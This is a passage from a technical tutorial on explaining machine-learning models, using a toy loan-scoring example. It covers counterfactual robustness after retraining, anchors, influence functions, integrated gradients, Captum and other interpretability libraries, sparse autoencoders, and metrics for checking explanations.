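If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.3, the applicant with neither advantage would have two equally close counterfactuals: a higher salary and a clean payment record. Real models produce many such ties, as well as near-ties that depend on how distance is measured. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that different counterfactual algorithms give different answers for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even a single method can return several counterfactuals for the same model and case.

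This lets the lender choose the answer that suits it. For instance, it could always mention salary and never mention a feature it would rather not discuss. Fixing the method, distance and random seed in advance limits this choice.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a fair way to narrow the options. The analyst pools the answers from several methods and drops any answer that another matches or beats on every criterion, such as distance and plausibility. If distance were the only criterion, this would remove the advice to give up a permanent contract. The applicant can then choose from the rest, since they know better than the lender whether a pay rise is realistic.

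### Advice that fails after retraining

Applicants need time to follow even good advice, and the lender may have retrained its model by the time they return. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals remain valid after a model changes. They trained neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals with eight methods, and tested each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of the network. Some versions had new training data, some had a different design or random starting point, and others had only slightly altered parameters.

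Counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues stayed valid only 52% to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset. Yet none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5% of the network's ordinary predictions on average. The likely reason is that the search stops just past the decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to reverse the outcome. These are some of the results for HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications:

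| Method | Still valid | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 |

RobX makes small random changes to the counterfactual and checks whether the model's score stays high and steady. If it doesn't, RobX moves the counterfactual towards a more stable approved case. On this dataset, the strict setting required about three times as much change as the method of Wachter and colleagues, with no measurable benefit over the balanced setting.

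APΔS tests counterfactuals against small random changes to the network's parameters. It appears to offer a good trade-off here, but on a breast cancer dataset its robustness was only 58.5% overall and 11% for networks with a new random starting point. The range of parameter changes it tested against was about six times wider on HELOC, which may explain the difference. This table alone isn't enough for a lender to choose a method, particularly if the lender uses XGBoost, since the benchmark covers only neural networks and numerical features. The lender can run the same test by retraining its own model on resampled data 25 times and counting how many of last month's counterfactuals still lead to approval.

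Two other studies favour the more cautious methods. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found that counterfactuals close to real data are more likely to remain valid across equally good models, though they require larger changes from the applicant under any one model. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) reports that when one value was missing from the input, the median validity was 85.6% for robust methods and 71.3% for the others.

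Robust advice has drawbacks that average distances don't show. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) found across 39 datasets that such advice steers people towards regions where approved cases dominate, which usually means behaving like the majority. As the advice became more robust, the gap between groups in how much they had to change tended to grow. Some methods kept recommending larger changes even after validity had reached its maximum.

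Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should help keep its advice valid when it retrains its model. Several retrained models are usually about equally accurate, and the lender can deploy the one that approves the most applicants who followed its earlier advice. If each model has a 60% chance of approving such an applicant, the chance that at least one of five independent models does so is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. The real gain is smaller because the lender can deploy only one model for everybody. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, the gain was largest when the advice had a medium chance of remaining valid after retraining, and close to zero when almost none of it did.

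Most of these methods took well under a second per case in the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, so computing time is a poor basis for judging them. The main difficulties are deciding which changes are reasonable and standing by the advice later. The effort is worthwhile when an applicant can act on the answer. It is worthwhile for the refused applicant, because the score of 0.9 could fall by 0.4 after retraining and the loan would still be approved.

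### Anchors

For guidance on similar applications, bank staff can use an anchor rule, as Jane's colleagues did. Its precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet it. The refused applicant's possible rules include:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conditions, so refuse | 75% | 100% |
| Salary above £20,000, so refuse | 50% | 50% |
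| Permanent contract, so refuse | 75% | 50% |
| Missed payment, so refuse | 100% | 50% |
| Missed payment and permanent contract, so refuse | 100% | 25% |

The contract rule has a precision of 75% even though the model ignores the contract, because the lender refuses 75% of all applications. A rule's precision means little without this base rate for comparison.

The standard search builds the rule from the bottom up:

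1. Start with no conditions and treat each fact about the applicant as a candidate.
2. For each candidate, generate cases that share the fact, fill in their other features from the training data, and count how often the model's decision matches the applicant's.
3. Spend more queries on candidates whose precision is too close to call.
4. Keep the best few rules and try adding another condition to each.
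5. Stop when a rule reaches the required precision, often 95%, with enough confidence. If several rules qualify, take the one with the highest coverage.

For the refused applicant, the search can stop at the rule "missed payment, so refuse". Because the search works from samples, it needs about 59 matching decisions in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rule's precision is above 95%. Far more queries are needed for a rule whose true precision is 96%.

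Like attributions, anchors do not show an applicant what would change the decision. For an applicant who has missed a payment and earns £20,000 or less, "missed payment, so refuse" and "salary of £20,000 or less, so refuse" are equally good anchors, but each omits the other obstacle.

Numerical features are also difficult because Alibi, by default, splits them at the quartiles of the training data. If two neighbouring cuts fall at £18,000 and £26,000, no rule can express the £20,000 threshold, so the search has to add other conditions or return a rule that covers a narrower group. The analyst can set the cuts by hand instead. Seldon also warns that anchors near a decision boundary can become long and complicated, which a reader may mistake for a fault in the model.

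Anchors justify the number of queries they need and Alibi's licence fee when staff handle many similar cases and need a rule they can remember. For a single complaint, a counterfactual is cheaper and more useful.

### Which training records mattered

Suppose the lender trained the loan model on records of 40 past loans, ten for each combination of salary and payment history. One borrower repaid in the group with neither advantage, three in each group with one advantage, and nine in the group with both. The learning algorithm sets each group's score to the share that repaid, which gives the earlier scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9.

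The refused applicant's score comes from a group with three repayments and seven defaults. If the lender retrained the model without one of the defaults, as in the deletion diagnostics Jane used on her noisy records, the score would rise to 3/9, or 0.333. Without four of them, it would be 3/6, or 0.5, and the lender would approve the loan. If four of the defaults were recording errors, the refusal would have no good basis. Records in the other groups do not affect this applicant's score.

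For linear models, Cook's distance measures the effect of a deletion on all the predictions together:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (p s²)

Here ŷⱼ is the prediction for record j, ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the same prediction after deleting record i, p is the number of coefficients and s² is the variance of the errors. A shortcut formula gives the exact value without retraining. The Python package statsmodels, which Belle and Papantonis recommend, and R's built-in stats package compute this value.

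The loan model is linear in H, N and their product, so the formula applies. The largest value, 0.15, belongs to the borrower who repaid despite having neither advantage and to the one who defaulted despite having both. Each default in the refused applicant's group has a value of only 0.017. A developer cleaning up the data should start with the two surprising records, but neither affects this refusal.

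Influence functions estimate the effect of a deletion for models that take too long to retrain. For a training record z and a prediction f(x), the estimate is

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of records, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Deleting one default from the refused applicant's group gives an estimate of +0.030, close to the true +0.033. Adding up the estimates for four defaults gives +0.12 and a score of 0.42, so the lender would conclude that the refusal stands. Retraining gives 0.5 and an approval. The estimate assumes that the deletion is a tiny change to the data, and four records out of ten is not tiny.

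Belle and Papantonis classify influence functions as model-agnostic, but the method needs gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which rules out ordinary tree ensembles such as XGBoost. For large neural networks, the main obstacle is the matrix A, which newer methods approximate or avoid. TracIn, for example, saves copies of the network during training, measures how closely the gradients for the training record and the explained case align in each copy, and adds up the results. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and averages over several trained networks. Captum, the PyTorch library, includes influence functions and TracIn.

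Checking these estimates against retraining is harder for a neural network than for the loan model, because the network's predictions vary from one retraining to the next. In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, deleting 1% to 10% of the training data at random changed 1.9% of predictions on average when the starting point stayed the same. Using a new random starting point with the same data changed 4.6% of predictions. That variation could easily hide the effect of one record. A fair test is therefore to retrain several times without the records that the method ranks highest, and several times without an equal number of random records, then compare the averages.

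Similar cases, such as those Alibi finds, are easier to understand than influence estimates, but they may not have shaped the model. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar case and adjusts it one feature at a time until it matches the case being explained. For example, an approved borrower's score might drop from 0.9 to 0.3 when the method adds a missed payment.

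A lender using XGBoost has to retrain the model to measure how training records affected it. If staff suspect a batch of records, retraining once without them shows the batch's overall effect, including any combined effect that individual estimates would miss. Testing 10,000 records one by one at a minute each would take a week, which is hard to justify without a specific suspicion. Influence estimates are worth computing when retraining takes a lot of time or computing power and there are too many suspect records to check by hand. Even then, they are mainly useful for deciding which records a person should look at first.

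## Explaining neural networks and language models

A lender that wants its model to read applicants' letters or scanned payslips will probably need a neural network, because XGBoost is designed for tables. Methods that only query the model still work on a network, but they become slow when the input has thousands of pixels or words. Gradient-based methods are faster because a single computation shows how the output responds to every input.

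### Integrated gradients

The simplest gradient method multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. This works for a linear model but fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of the output's rise to x, even though x caused it.

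Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input x. A point on the line is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output F changes along the line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left and one term per feature on the right. Each term is that feature's attribution:

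IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness.

To apply this method to the loan score, we let H and N take any value between 0 and 1. We compare an applicant with a higher salary and no missed payment, (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between them, both features equal α, so the gradient for salary, 0.2 + 0.4N, becomes 0.2 + 0.4α. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Payment history also gets 0.4, so the total is 0.8, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the baseline score of 0.1. The gradients at (1, 1) are 0.6 each and add up to 1.2, which counts the interaction twice.

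Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. If it takes the gradient at the end of each step, both loan attributions are 0.4 + 0.2/m, so their total is 0.82 with 20 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. An analyst can compare the total with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if the gap is too large.

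The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Computing Shapley values for a 100-by-100-pixel image would take 10,000 queries for a single ordering of the pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs cover only certain kinds of method, chosen in advance. Shapley values also treat interchangeable features equally, but they average over many paths and can give different answers. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally.

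For yes/no features, the straight line causes a further problem. Consider a small network with one hidden neuron:

score = 0.1 + 0.2H + 0.2N + 0.4 × ReLU(2H + N − 2)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the last term adds 0.4 for an applicant who meets both conditions and nothing for anyone else. Every real applicant gets the same score as before. But integrated gradients now gives salary 0.47 and payment history 0.33, because the two models differ when a condition is partly met, which never happens with a real applicant. Shapley values remain at 0.4 each because they use only whole values. A lender whose network reads a table of yes/no features should therefore use Shapley values and keep integrated gradients for images and text.

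### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients always gives an attribution of zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the refused applicant's missed payment therefore gets zero, as it did when SHAP used a single row of zeros. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but a baseline of zeros would make it look unimportant. Similarly, a black baseline image makes the black parts of a killer whale look unimportant.

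Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal. Among the alternatives for images, a blurred copy favours fine detail, and random noise can match some pixels by chance. The image furthest from the original avoids matches but carries a lot of information about the original.

A method called expected gradients reduces the problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from the data. For the original loan formula, averaging over all eight kinds of applicant gives the refused applicant +0.15 for salary and −0.25 for the missed payment, the same as SHAP. The analyst still has to choose which cases to draw from, and that choice matters as much as it does for SHAP.

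### Reaching layers and neurons with Captum

Captum, a PyTorch library, applies attribution at three levels (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2020). Primary attribution estimates how much each input contributes to the model's output. Layer attribution estimates how much each neuron in a hidden layer contributes to the output, and neuron attribution estimates how much each input contributes to the activation of one hidden neuron.

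Captum uses hooks to reach hidden layers, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the network. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever data pass through a chosen module, one of the network's building blocks. It can record or change the module's activations (the numbers it outputs), or act on the gradients as they travel back.

In the small loan network, the hidden neuron's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the approved applicant, and its weight is 0.4. `LayerConductance`, which extends integrated gradients to hidden neurons, therefore attributes 0.4 to it, out of a total of 0.8. Captum's *Layer Attribution* directs users to `NeuronConductance` to break this 0.4 down by input. Here, salary receives 0.27 and payment history receives 0.13.

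Hooks can fail depending on how the developer wrote the network. According to Captum's documentation, a few methods don't work properly if the code calls ReLU as a plain function, because there is no module to attach a hook to. One of them is DeepLift, which compares activations with those at a baseline. DeepLift also needs a separate module for each use of ReLU. Following these rules while building the network is easier than fixing it before an audit.

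Captum splits large jobs into pieces to save memory and can spread them over several processors. In a test on one image, integrated gradients with 2,990 steps took 42 seconds on one GPU and 15 seconds on eight.

Zennit, another PyTorch library, specialises in layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. Zennit lets the analyst set a different rule for each type of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this method can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so the result depends partly on how the developer built the network.

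Xplique is mainly for TensorFlow and offers two kinds of explanation besides attribution. *Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes a module that searches for an input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron, which suggests what the neuron responds to. Another module takes a concept the analyst supplies, such as stripes, finds the corresponding direction in a layer's activations, and tests how much that direction matters to the model's decision.

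### Attribution for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores every number in the embedding, and the software adds up these scores to get one score per token. The usual baseline is an embedding of zeros. This baseline doesn't correspond to any text, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well. They suggest that this is because training leaves unimportant words with embeddings close to zero.

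They tried this on a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The network correctly associated the phrase "how many" with a number, but it also associated the name "charles" with a yes/no answer, which accuracy figures alone wouldn't have revealed.

A classifier makes one prediction for a whole text, while a generative model makes one for each token of its reply. Scoring the influence of every prompt token on every reply token therefore gives 10,000 scores for a 200-token prompt and a 50-token reply. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader select one output token and highlights the input words that influenced it. Inseq, which is designed for text generation, can also explain why the model chose one token over another. Earlier words in the reply also influence later ones. For example, once a model has written "unfortunately", a refusal is likely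 to follow whatever the prompt contained.

Captum can score a whole reply or each of its tokens, but LIME and Kernel SHAP don't provide scores for individual tokens, according to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*. Captum can also process the reply in a single pass instead of token by token, which is faster but may change the results slightly.

Repeated or related words cause the same problem as duplicate columns in a table. Suppose a network scores an application letter at 0.3 if it mentions a missed payment and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the letter mentions the payment twice, deleting either mention changes nothing, so occlusion (deleting or masking one piece at a time) scores both at zero. Shapley values give each mention −0.3, and deleting both shows the full effect of −0.6. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* shows how to define features in a prompt by hand, so an analyst can treat all the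 mentions as one feature.

Explaining a 10,000-token document by deleting one token at a time takes 10,000 queries, and that many scores are hard to read. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a tool that combines token scores into scores for words, sentences or paragraphs, so a developer can see which worked example in a prompt had the most influence. An analyst using deletion could test 20 paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the important ones. This search would miss a fact that appears in two paragraphs, just as occlusion missed the repeated payment, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

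Interpreto works at the word level by default. It offers ten attribution methods for both classifiers and generative models, and most explanations take seconds. Unless the user changes the setting, it explains a classifier's raw scores rather than its probabilities, so the earlier check on units also applies here.

### Five methods compared on DeBERTa-v3

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) tested how far different kinds of explainability method agree. DeBERTa-v3, a language model with about 400 million parameters, sorted 5,000 medical abstracts into five categories without any training on them. It did this by scoring how well each abstract supported five descriptions of each category.

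The researchers then took one correctly classified abstract from each category and explained its classification with SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input × gradient, and attention × gradient. Attention × gradient uses attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token. For each method, the researchers kept the 20 tokens with the largest scores. They compared every pair of lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens the two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two.

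| Category | Abstracts classified correctly | Mean agreement | Main shared tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours | 85.7% | 0.33 | metastatic |
| Heart and circulation | 84.2% | 0.28 | parameters, metabolic |
| Digestive system | 76.7% | 0.30 | liver |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.24 | flap |
| General conditions | 6.0% | 0.17 | none |

The overall mean was 0.27, so two lists of 20 typically had eight or nine tokens in common. Two random lists from a text with 200 different tokens would share only about two. Still, a reader who saw only one method's list would miss most of the tokens that another method ranked as important.

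Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods from the same family agree more, and that agreement rises with accuracy. The evidence for both claims is thin. SHAP and LIME had a mean agreement of 0.31, but input × gradient and occlusion, which work quite differently, reached 0.29, and each mean comes from five texts. The agreement figure for each category comes from a single abstract. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a sensible reason. In the nervous system abstract, all five methods picked "flap", apparently a surgical term.

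The researchers also used SHAP to examine five misclassified abstracts, an analysis that may be more useful to a developer. The model had labelled one of them, a safety study of lung biopsies, as a tumour case, and the word "biopsy" contributed most to that label. A developer can test this by replacing the word and running the model again.

Standard libraries had limited support for DeBERTa-v3's form of attention, so the team had to implement three of the five methods itself. It's worth trying a library on the exact model before planning an audit around that library.

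### Reading and editing activations

Attributions connect inputs to outputs, but an analyst has to examine the activations to find out what happens in between. TransformerLens loads many open language models into a standard form with a named hook at each stage, so the same code works on different models. NNsight wraps the original PyTorch model instead. Both libraries can save activations and replace them while the model is running. Interpreto uses NNsight to split models into parts.

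Activation patching tests what an activation does by replacing it with the value from another run. In the small loan network, the hidden neuron is 1 for the approved applicant and 0 for the refused one. If the analyst copies the 1 into the refused applicant's run, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the network approves the loan. The neuron therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 difference between the two applicants' scores, and the other 0.2 comes directly from N. Activation patching can mislead when the edit produces a state that the network never reaches on its own.

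Single neurons in a language model are rarely this tidy, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

f = ReLU(Va + b), â = Wf + c

Training chooses V, W, b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations and the second penalises using many features. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features but reconstructs the activations less accurately. SAELens can train these autoencoders or load pretrained ones. Poché and colleagues warn that training a large one can take hours.

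Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most or asking a language model for a label. Poché and colleagues show the results of a simpler decomposition for a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 100 news texts. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which are hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept makes no sense, nobody can currently tell whether the problem is in the model, the decomposition or the label.

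Features can also affect one another across layers. The circuit-tracer library draws a graph of these effects, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the next token. To build the graph, it replaces parts of the model with sparse approximations, so the graph partly describes those approximations. An analyst should confirm any important link by editing the feature in the original model. People can look up features and explore such graphs on the Neuronpedia website.

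### Do these methods beat simpler ones?

Two studies compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines, and the autoencoders did poorly. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods could steer a model towards a concept or detect a concept in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, while detection worked better using the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Autoencoder features performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

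Both studies used concepts that the researchers had chosen beforehand, which favours the simple methods. A bank that wants to know whether its network has encoded applicants' sex can label some examples and train a linear classifier on the activations. A sparse autoencoder makes more sense when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

Later work on the libraries doesn't change this conclusion. Poché and colleagues mention a 2026 case study on aviation notices as a sign that Interpreto is useful in practice, but their own tests check that the code works correctly and don't compare Interpreto's explanations with a simpler approach. In 2026, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues measured agreement but didn't test whether any of the methods helped people find errors. A team should therefore start by deleting words from the input and rerunning the model, and move on to the more complicated tools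 only if that doesn't answer its question.

### What a user can do without the weights

Many language models are available only through an interface that accepts text and returns text. A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, and most of the methods in this section need them:

| Method | Needs the weights? | Through an interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting or replacing words | No | Possible |
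| LIME and Kernel SHAP | No | Possible, but with many paid queries |
| Integrated gradients, attention methods | Yes | Not possible |
| Reading or editing activations | Yes | Not possible |
| Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | Yes, plus an autoencoder or similar for that model | Not possible |

Some interfaces return the probabilities of output tokens, so the user can measure how these change when a word is removed from the prompt. If the interface returns only text, the user has to run each version of the prompt many times and count the results. Suppose a model recommends approval in 30% of runs with the original application and in 90% when the missed payment is removed. Twenty runs of each are enough to see the difference. The user would need about 1,400 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level.

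A user could instead explain an open model that gives similar answers, but like any surrogate, it may compute them differently. The original model's explanation of itself is more generated text and needs testing like any other output. If a lender expects to need gradients or activations, it has to choose a model with open weights at the start or get the provider to run the analysis.

### The pipeline for text

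The seven steps still apply, with different methods. Suppose a lender uses a classifier to sort complaint letters by urgency and a generative model to summarise applicants' files:

| Step | Text classifier | Generative model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Question | Why did this letter get this label? | Why does the summary contain this statement? |
| 2. Transparent benchmark | Linear model on word counts | Fixed template filled in from the records |
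| 3. Global behaviour | Errors by type of letter; words with the largest average attributions | Errors across a set of test files, including pairs that differ in one fact |
| 4. Single predictions | Integrated gradients or deletion, by word | Attribution of the chosen statement to sections of the file |
| 5. Alternatives and rules | Smallest edit that changes the label; anchors | Change one fact and generate the summary again several times |
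| 6. Checks | A method from another family; removal of the top words | The same, repeated over several outputs |
| 7. Operation | Save the tokenizer, baseline and target class | Save the full prompt, output, model version and sampling settings |

The benchmark is worth including for text because a linear model on word counts takes little compute to train, and its coefficients show which words it relies on. If it sorts letters almost as well as the network, the lender can use it instead and avoid most of the work in this section.

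For the generative model, changing the input and regenerating the summary is often the most informative step. Suppose a summary says the applicant has a history of late payments, and attribution points to the payment records. The analyst changes the records to show no missed payments and generates 20 new summaries. If most of them still mention late payments, the statement probably has another source, such as a letter elsewhere in the file or an association the model learned in training. The analyst can then remove the letter and repeat the test.

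## Checking explanations before relying on them

The checks in step 6 of the pipeline should run in a fixed order, because if one fails, the results of later checks are meaningless. The analyst first tests whether the software did the calculation correctly, then whether the explanation reflects the model, and finally whether readers draw the right conclusions from it.

### Software checks

The attributions should add up to the difference between the base value and the score that the lender's decision uses. Checking this sum catches many interface errors, but not all. If two columns were swapped, so that the refused applicant's −0.25 went to salary and the +0.15 to payment history, the total would still be −0.1.

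Repeated runs should also agree. An exact method should return the same numbers every time, apart from rounding. For sampling methods such as LIME, the analyst should change the random seed between runs. Variation of 0.02 between runs doesn't matter when the attributions are −0.25 and +0.15, but a ranking based on a difference of 0.01 would be unreliable.

The most informative software check is to plant a feature with a known effect. The analyst adds a column Z, which is 0 or 1 equally often and unrelated to the other features, and wraps the model in a function that uses it:

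```
def planted(rows):
    return score(rows[:, :3]) + 0.1 * rows[:, 3]
```

For an applicant with Z = 1, interventional SHAP should give Z an attribution of 0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05 and leave the other attributions unchanged. A second column that the function ignores should get zero. These values are known even if the model inside the wrapper is opaque.

An additive effect is easy to find, so it's worth planting an interaction too. If the function adds 0.2 only when two planted columns are both 1, each column should get +0.075 for an applicant who has both. SHAP's tree routine doesn't work on a wrapped model, so for XGBoost the analyst must train a test copy on data with a planted effect. This makes the test approximate, because the copy may not learn the effect perfectly.

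### Testing faithfulness

A deletion test removes features from most to least important and records the model's score after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with all features removed and adds them back in the same order, so the score should rise quickly.

Take an approved applicant with a higher salary, no missed payment and a permanent contract. Salary and payment history each have a Shapley value of +0.25, and the contract has zero. If the analyst replaces a removed feature with values from the background data and averages the scores, the tests give:

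| Test and order | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion: salary, payment, contract | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.575 |
| Deletion: contract, salary, payment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.700 |
| Insertion: salary, payment, contract | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.700 |
| Insertion: contract, salary, payment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.575 |

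A low average is good for deletion and a high one is good for insertion, so the order that puts the contract last does better on both tests. The averages mean little without a comparison. Deleting the three features in random order gives 0.633 on average, and an explanation whose deletion average is no lower than that has failed.

The refused applicant is harder to test. Removing the missed payment raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6, and removing salary as well lowers it to 0.4. An analyst who expects important features to raise the score would misread this curve. In such cases, it's better to measure the size of each change, regardless of direction.

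The choice of replacement values matters as much here as it does when computing attributions. For example, replacing features with zeros would leave the refused applicant's missed payment in place. Correlated features also cause problems, because a feature left in place can carry some of the same information as the one removed.

A sensitivity test makes small changes to the input and measures how much the explanation changes. Large changes in the explanation are suspicious, but they can be correct. Suppose the refused applicant's salary falls from £20,100 to £19,900. The score drops from 0.3 to 0.1, salary's Shapley value changes from +0.15 to −0.15, and the missed payment's changes from −0.25 to −0.15. The explanation changes a lot because the model's output does. The test is therefore most useful on pairs of cases with similar inputs and nearly the same score.

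The randomised-weights test replaces a neural network's learned parameters with random numbers and explains the same case again. The explanation should change substantially. If a heatmap of a scanned payslip looks the same afterwards, it probably reflects the edges in the image. Tree ensembles have no weights to randomise in this way, but a lender can train a second XGBoost model on shuffled outcomes and compare its explanations with those of the original. Passing either test is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a badly wrong explanation can also change when the model does.

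### What Quantus and xai_evals compute

Quantus is a Python library for scoring explanations of PyTorch and TensorFlow networks. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 metrics in the library. Nineteen alter the input, including a version of the deletion test called pixel flipping and several sensitivity measures. Seven compare the explanation with a known right answer, such as the region of an image that contains the object. The other ten include three versions of the randomised-weights test and measures of how many features an explanation uses.

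Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, describe a smaller package that also covers tables, so it can score SHAP and LIME explanations of XGBoost models. Three of its formulas for tables are:

- *Faithfulness* changes one feature at a time, multiplies the absolute change in the model's output by the absolute attribution of that feature, and averages the results.
- *Sensitivity* is the average absolute change in the attributions after a small change to the input.
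- *Sparseness* is the share of features with an attribution of zero.

It also has *comprehensiveness*, the fall in the score after removing the top features, and *sufficiency*, the gap between the original score and the score with only those features.

Applying the first three formulas to the refused applicant shows how metrics can conflict. Here, faithfulness flips each feature in turn, and sensitivity uses the fall in salary from £20,100 to £19,900:

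| Explanation (salary, missed payment, contract) | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP in probabilities: +0.15, −0.25, 0 | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.33 |
| The same with the signs reversed: −0.15, +0.25, 0 | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.33 |
| SHAP in log-odds: +0.887, −1.310, 0 | 0.321 | 0.732 | 0.33 |
| Missed payment only: 0, −0.10, 0 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| The same values for every applicant: 0.20, 0.20, 0 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.33 |

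Good explanations are supposed to have high faithfulness, low sensitivity and high sparseness. The log-odds version scores best on faithfulness only because its numbers are larger. The explanation that ignores the applicant altogether scores best on sensitivity, and the one that leaves out salary scores best on sparseness. The faithfulness formula ignores signs, so it gives the correct explanation and its exact opposite the same score.

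Part of this conflict is unavoidable, because accuracy, stability and brevity are different goals. The lender should decide in advance which metric fits the use of the explanation, because choosing afterwards would let it pick whichever metric favours its preferred method. It should also compare only explanations expressed in the same unit.

The metrics' names and formulas can also be confusing. Seth and colleagues print a sample result with a faithfulness of −0.57 and a complexity of 4.0, but their formulas can't produce a negative faithfulness or a complexity above 1, so the code appears to calculate something different from the published definitions. Their monotonicity formula for tabular data is the share of neighbouring column pairs whose attributions have the same sign. It doesn't use the model, and reordering the columns can change the result.

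For images, Seth and colleagues expand MPRT as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness" and give a formula that uses only changes in the model's output, so every explanation of the same image would get the same score. In Quantus, which xai_evals uses to compute its image metrics, MPRT stands for the model parameter randomisation test, so the code may be right and the description wrong. Peter and colleagues also found two different metrics called "sufficiency". A reported score should come with the library's name and version and the formula, and an analyst should try the metric on the loan example before trusting it.

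### The same method in different frameworks

In August 2026, Peter and colleagues published a review of software for time series classification, where a model assigns a category to a sequence of measurements such as a heart recording. They ran five searches on GitHub in December 2025 and got 750 results, which included 589 distinct repositories. They removed those that few users had bookmarked or copied, leaving 115. They then excluded software that didn't claim to support time series, had too few methods and metrics, couldn't be installed as a Python package or lacked adequate documentation.

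Six frameworks remained:

| Framework | Explanation methods | Methods specific to time series | Evaluation metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
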